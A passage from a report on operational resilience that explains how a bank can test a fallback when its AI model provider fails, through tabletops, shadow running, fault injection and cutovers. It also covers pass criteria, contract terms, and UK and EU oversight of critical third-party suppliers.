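Tabletops also take little time. The one sketched above would take seven people about three hours each, plus the time to write the script. Cy-Phy 23, by contrast, took almost two years to plan and deliver, and Public Safety Canada concluded that a narrower scope would have helped, partly because some participants had exercise fatigue. UNICC has run more than 40 tabletops for over 1,000 people in two years. A bank could repeat a small tabletop whenever it changes models, which would also reduce how much participants forget.

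The low cost tempts firms to stop at the tabletop exercise. The note-taker can help them resist by listing every claim the plan depends on that nobody in the room can prove. For the payments bank, the list might include the 5,000 payments a day, the second provider's promise of capacity, and the belief that somebody would notice a bad update within a week. Each claim needs an owner and a date by which the bank will have checked it with real cases, a real contract or a real switch.

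## What do live tests add, and what must the AI provider supply?

In a *live test*, a firm switches, loads or injects faults into working systems, or a close copy of them, and measures what happens. A live test can settle questions that a tabletop leaves open, such as how many payments the bank's reviewers can really clear without the model. It also costs more and can hurt real customers, so the payments bank should begin with the gentlest kind and move on only after passing it. (The bank's numbers are still invented.)

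### Replaying old cases

The bank sends the fallback model past payments with known outcomes and compares the model's recommendations with what happened. This measures the quality of the recommendations and shows whether the bank's software can read them.

The sample has to contain enough fraud to measure how often the fallback misses it. If the average fraud is £1,000, the £200,000 of fraud that the bank holds each day comes from about 200 of its 10,000 held payments. A random sample of 2,500 old held payments would then include only about 50 frauds. If the fallback recommended releasing 20 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be 28% to 54%. With 500 frauds and 200 misses, the interval narrows to 36% to 44%. The bank should therefore pick old frauds deliberately, and use a separate sample of honest payments to count wrongful refusals.

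Replaying 10,000 cases at 2p each costs only £200. Reviewers' time costs more, and the bank needs it to find out which bad drafts they would catch. Reviewing 1,000 replayed cases would take the whole team about two hours. Customers face little risk as long as the bank may lawfully send their records to the second provider.

Some "known" outcomes in old cases are guesses, because the bank may never have learned whether a payment it refused was fraudulent. Old cases also can't include scams that criminals invented after the cases were collected.

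### Running the fallback alongside the main model

In *shadow running*, the fallback receives the same live payments as the main model, but reviewers don't see its drafts. The bank can measure the fallback's speed, its failed requests and how often it disagrees with the main model on current cases.

Suppose the two models disagree on 600 of the day's 10,000 payments. Each model can only release or refuse a payment, so exactly one is right when they disagree, and staff need to recheck only those 600 to compare the models. If the main model was right 500 times and the fallback 100 times, the fallback made 400 more errors that day. If the main model made 200 errors in total, the fallback made 600.

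This comparison misses the 100 payments a day that both models get wrong. To find them, the bank would also have to check some payments on which the models agree.

Shadow running for a month at 2p a payment would cost £6,000, plus the time for rechecking. The main danger comes from a fallback that can take actions, such as messaging customers or changing records. The bank has to block those actions, or customers may get two messages about one payment.

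### Injecting faults

To inject faults, engineers place a small program between the bank's software and the model, and have it return errors, delays or wrong answers. Incidents from earlier sections suggest what to inject:

| Injected fault | Where the idea comes from | What the bank checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "too many requests" error on every call | OpenAI wrongly returned this code to Codex users in June 2026 | Engineers recognise an outage and don't blame the bank's own usage |
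| Answers that take a minute each | A provider short of capacity | The software gives up and switches |
| A connection that drops halfway through a case | Running sessions failed when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 | No payment goes out twice |
| A written note where the software expects a number | A second model that lays out its answers differently | The software rejects the answer instead of misreading it |
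| A weaker model's answers under the usual name | New requests went to Opus 4.8 that same night | The daily quality check raises an alarm |

The test should also count retries. If the software retries each failed request up to three times, it sends four requests per payment during a complete outage. When half of all requests fail at random, it sends an average of 1.875 per payment, so a provider that is already failing gets almost twice its normal load. Automatic retries made OpenAI's 20 April outage worse.

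Researchers have begun to run such tests on AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 1,280 runs of tasks such as scheduling and customer support, while injecting timeouts, usage limits, partial answers and changed data formats into the tools they used. Usage limits were the most damaging fault. In a separate part of the study, small changes to the wording of tasks cut the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, so a bank that tests its fallback on one fixed set of prompts may overestimate the fallback's reliability. The study's method is more useful than its numbers, because both models are now old and the faults were in the agents' tools, not the models themselves.

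Wrong answers are harder to inject because they must look plausible. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted errors in the work of agents in a team. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent oversaw two others that could also consult each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements. A bank might likewise limit the harm from a faulty model by changing who checks its work.

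The payments bank could test its reviewers by slipping 100 drafts that it knows to be wrong into their work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. The bank should use closed cases or stop the money before it leaves, because otherwise a missed error would let a real fraud through. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

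Setting up the faults might take a few engineers several weeks. The bank can test most of them in a copy of the live system, where a mistake harms nobody. But a copy rarely has the same traffic or permissions as the original, so the bank should eventually repeat the safest tests in production.

### Cutting over real work

In a cutover, the bank turns off its main model for a fixed period and handles real payments without it. Only a cutover shows whether the logins work, whether staff remember how to judge a case unaided, and how fast they tire.

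The bank can estimate the harm in advance. The fallback makes 400 more errors a day, so each hour of a full cutover adds about 17 wrong decisions. A sensible first test would send 5% of payments to the fallback for one quiet morning, with a second reviewer on large payments and a named person ready to stop the test.

Testing the staff without any model causes a different kind of harm. During an eight-hour test, 3,333 payments arrive and reviewers clear 1,333, leaving 2,000 waiting. Some customers wait almost five hours, well within the 24-hour tolerance, and the team needs another full day to clear the queue after the model returns. A 40-hour test would breach the tolerance, so the bank has to estimate the later hours from the earlier ones. That estimate may be too optimistic because staff get tired.

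Another option is to use the fallback all the time. Form3, a payments technology company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, and a bank could similarly send 5% of its payments to the second model every day. This would keep its staff in practice and the contract and connection active. But the weaker model would make 20 extra errors a day, so after 20 days it would have made as many extra errors as in a full day's cutover. Constant use makes more sense when the two models are about equally good.

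Banks already accept live tests in cybersecurity. The Bank of England runs CBEST, in which specialists carry out controlled attacks on firms' live systems. UK Finance reports that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and a related scheme, STAR-FS. A bank that lets testers attack its payment systems should also be able to tolerate a planned outage of one model for a morning.

### When does the fallback pass?

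The bank needs a pass condition that combines time, volume and quality. For an 18-day outage, it could require that no payment waits more than 24 hours, that no more than 10,000 payments are waiting at any time, and that reviewers release no more than £1 million in fraudulent payments in total.

Suppose the bank tries the same fallback in two ways. In one, reviewers accept most of the fallback's drafts and can clear 11,000 payments a day, but they release 40% of the fraud. In the other, they recheck the larger payments, clear 9,500 a day and release 20%.

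| Over 18 days | Limit | Reviewers accept most drafts | Reviewers recheck larger payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest wait | 24 hours | No queue | 21.6 hours |
| Most payments waiting | 10,000 | No queue | 9,000 |
| Fraud released | £1 million | £1.44 million | £720,000 |
| Result | | Fails on quality | Passes |

The faster method looks better on every measure a traditional outage test records. It would also pass a two-day test, releasing only £160,000 of fraud. To catch the problem, the bank has to multiply the daily loss by the length of the outage. Over 18 days, it can release no more than about £55,600 a day, or 28% of the fraud.

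The slower method passes narrowly. If the outage included one month-end day, with 12,000 arrivals instead of 10,000, the queue would reach 11,000 and the bank would fail the test.

All three measurements have to come from the same run. Otherwise the bank could measure speed in a run where reviewers simply accept drafts and quality in a run where they take their time, and pass with a combination of speed and quality that no real team could achieve. The test also needs a limit on wrongful refusals, because a model that refused every payment would create no queue and release no fraudulent payments.

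The FCA's recent examples of good and poor practice support including quality in the tests. *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the regulator urged firms to focus on consumer outcomes as well as resilience. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a warning about overreliance that is directly relevant to fallbacks, since a firm that has never worked without its provider can't know how much it relies on it. But the examples don't require firms to run live tests. They are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains.

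Some of the examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from AI Live Testing, a scheme that supports firms trying out AI in real markets. The scheme does not test what happens when the AI fails. The FCA could test this by asking participants to switch the model off for an hour before the trial ends.

### What a firm can't test alone

A bank can pass all four tests and still fail in a real incident, because it tested the second provider when no other bank needed it. Ten thousand extra requests a day probably make no difference to a large AI company. Ten banks could switch to the second provider together for an hour at an agreed time, which would show how it rations its capacity, but they might slow the service for everyone else. The provider could more safely run a load test with artificial requests and share the result.

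Capacity depends on people as well as computers. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed how concentration of computing power and specialist expertise could limit firms' response when a widely used AI service fails. If every bank needs the same few engineers to adjust its prompts, spare computing power won't help much on the first day.

A bank also can't rehearse the provider's return to an earlier model version. It can practise requesting the change, but only the provider knows whether the old version is still ready to run and how long the switch would take. The bank could reasonably ask how long the provider's latest rehearsal took.

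Staged rollouts make faulty updates harder for customers to detect. Suppose a provider sends a random 10% of the bank's requests to a new version that raises the error rate on those requests from 2% to 5%. The bank's overall error rate rises only to 2.3%. Its daily check of 200 decisions, which raises an alarm at 10 errors, has less than a 2% chance of catching the fault each day, so detection takes about 55 days on average.

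If the provider labelled each answer with the version that produced it, the bank could take all 200 checks from the 1,000 payments the new version had handled. The chance of an alarm would return to 55% a day. Labelling would cost the provider almost nothing and improve detection more than a large increase in the bank's checking.

Some providers may stage a rollout by customer instead of by request. A bank in the last group would benefit from earlier customers finding problems, but not every bank can be in that group.

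Customers also lack information about the provider's own suppliers. A customer might know which cloud region it uses, but not which data centres take over when that region is full. Those data centres can change when the provider signs a new deal, as Anthropic did with SpaceXAI in May 2026.

### What to ask for in the contract

A bank should ask its main and second providers for:

- a version label on every answer, and notice of changes to models, system prompts and safety filters
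- the right to stay on a version for a fixed period, and to return to it within a stated time
- a guaranteed number of requests per minute in an emergency, and the provider's rules for rationing the rest
- the clouds and data centres behind the service, with notice when they change
- a test connection that reproduces the provider's real errors and delays
- after a fault, its start and end times and a list of the bank's affected requests
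- a named contact at any hour, and participation in one exercise a year
- a period of continued service after either side ends the contract

Guaranteed capacity is probably the most expensive item, since the bank would pay for it all year and rarely use it. It is also hard to verify, because a provider could sell the same spare capacity to ten banks and none of them could tell from its own contract.

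When the AI comes inside another company's product, the bank has to ask that company to obtain these terms and pass them on. Even a direct customer may have little bargaining power, which is a reason to agree standard terms across the industry. Breeden told Parliament that a taskforce of the industry group CMORG had published an agreed way to divide responsibility for security risks between AI providers and financial firms. That approach could be extended to cover capacity and rollback. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the UK technology trade body techUK, calls for more transparency from providers, and for financial firms to map their dependencies and plan for substitutes.

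EU law gives firms more support. When an ICT service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to cover, among other things, service levels, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, rights of inspection and audit, and a transition period on exit. The supplier must also test its own contingency plans and cooperate with the customer's controlled cyberattack tests. These terms apply whether or not regulators consider the supplier critical, so they can apply to an AI company when any EU bank relies on it.

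### Which suppliers do regulators oversee?

In the UK, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it thinks a failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system (Financial Services and Markets Act, *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties*). The designation of the four cloud companies described at the start took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

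Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the designated companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are, and they develop foundation models and sell access to them through their clouds. But no company on the list is mainly a model supplier. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to finance, not its wider operations. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that oversight covers a model it reaches through a designated cloud company.

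The rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a supplier only after it is designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). As the regulators explain in supervisory statement SS6/24, a designated supplier must regularly test, using severe but plausible scenarios, whether it could keep each systemic service within a maximum tolerable level of disruption. It must also rehearse its incident management plan with a representative sample of the firms it serves, and manage the risks from changes to its services and from its own suppliers. Regulators can also order outside reviews of a supplier, as they already do for financial firms (Claims Journal, 2024).

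These duties cover most of what a bank can't test alone. If the Treasury designated an AI provider, the provider's model updates would be changes to a systemic service, and its data centres would be part of the supply chain it must manage. The incident rehearsal would include both the provider and its customers.

The EU's regime started earlier. In November 2025, the three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, published a first list of 19 critical ICT suppliers under DORA. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The authorities must update the list every year.

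One of the authorities becomes the lead overseer of each supplier. The overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, for example on security or subcontracting. A supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supplier doesn't have to follow a recommendation, but it must explain a refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend their use of the service, which in the case of an AI provider would cause the loss of service that the tests prepare for.

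### Should regulators compel AI providers to take part?

A poll at an October 2025 workshop on AI and financial stability showed support for legal requirements on AI providers. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), held the workshop with the finance ministry, the central bank and the Global Risk Institute, and more than 50 experts attended. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports that when asked to choose the two steps that would most strengthen resilience, 52% of those polled chose legislation on AI service providers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and only 27% chose moving AI models to alternative suppliers. Participants thought that rules requiring firms to diversify would be difficult because there are few suppliers and switching is hard.

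The poll was small, and it measured the preferences of regulators, financial firms and academics more than what would work. Mandatory incident reporting got only 4%, or about two votes, although reports on past failures would help firms write better scenarios. Workshop participants also wanted firms to test their third-party contingency plans rigorously under a range of severe but plausible scenarios, and regulators to settle in advance who does what in a crisis.

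The best argument for compelling providers to cooperate is that some of the information is available only from them. Shared tests would also save effort, since a provider could run one load test instead of answering the same question from a hundred customers.

Cost is a fair objection, but a modest one if regulators designate few companies. The UK authorities are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers that are charged may pass the cost on to the banks. The cost would be small compared with what OpenAI or Anthropic spends on computers, but a small model developer might stop selling to banks, which would leave the sector with fewer fallbacks.

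Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Spare capacity is a commercial secret, and an attacker could use a list of data centres and their weak points. But banks don't need the raw figures. A provider could give them to the regulator, which could then tell each bank only what it would receive in a given scenario, such as drafts for 30% of its payments.

Jurisdiction is the hardest problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 15% of the financial firms it surveyed used DeepSeek, which is Chinese. The UK can designate foreign companies, such as BlackRock and Bloomberg, but it can't overrule their governments. If Anthropic had been a critical third party in June 2026, it might have had to rehearse how to warn British banks, but it would still have had to switch Fable 5 off. Different demands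 from each country would also waste effort, and Bloomberg's European director told Wraight's publication that "a coherent global approach will be key".

It is also unclear whether any AI provider yet meets the legal test for designation. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms did not appear to have adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. She confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability. When the first designations came in July, the Treasury Committee welcomed them but said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as well, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

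To judge whether an AI provider should be designated, the authorities need to know how many important services would breach their tolerances if it disappeared, because its popularity alone wouldn't meet the test. They could find out by asking each bank for the results of its own cutovers and by running a sector test with the largest AI providers. If many banks breached their tolerances together, the Treasury would have good evidence for designation. If a provider declined to take part, the regulators could still run the scenario and assume that it had no spare capacity.
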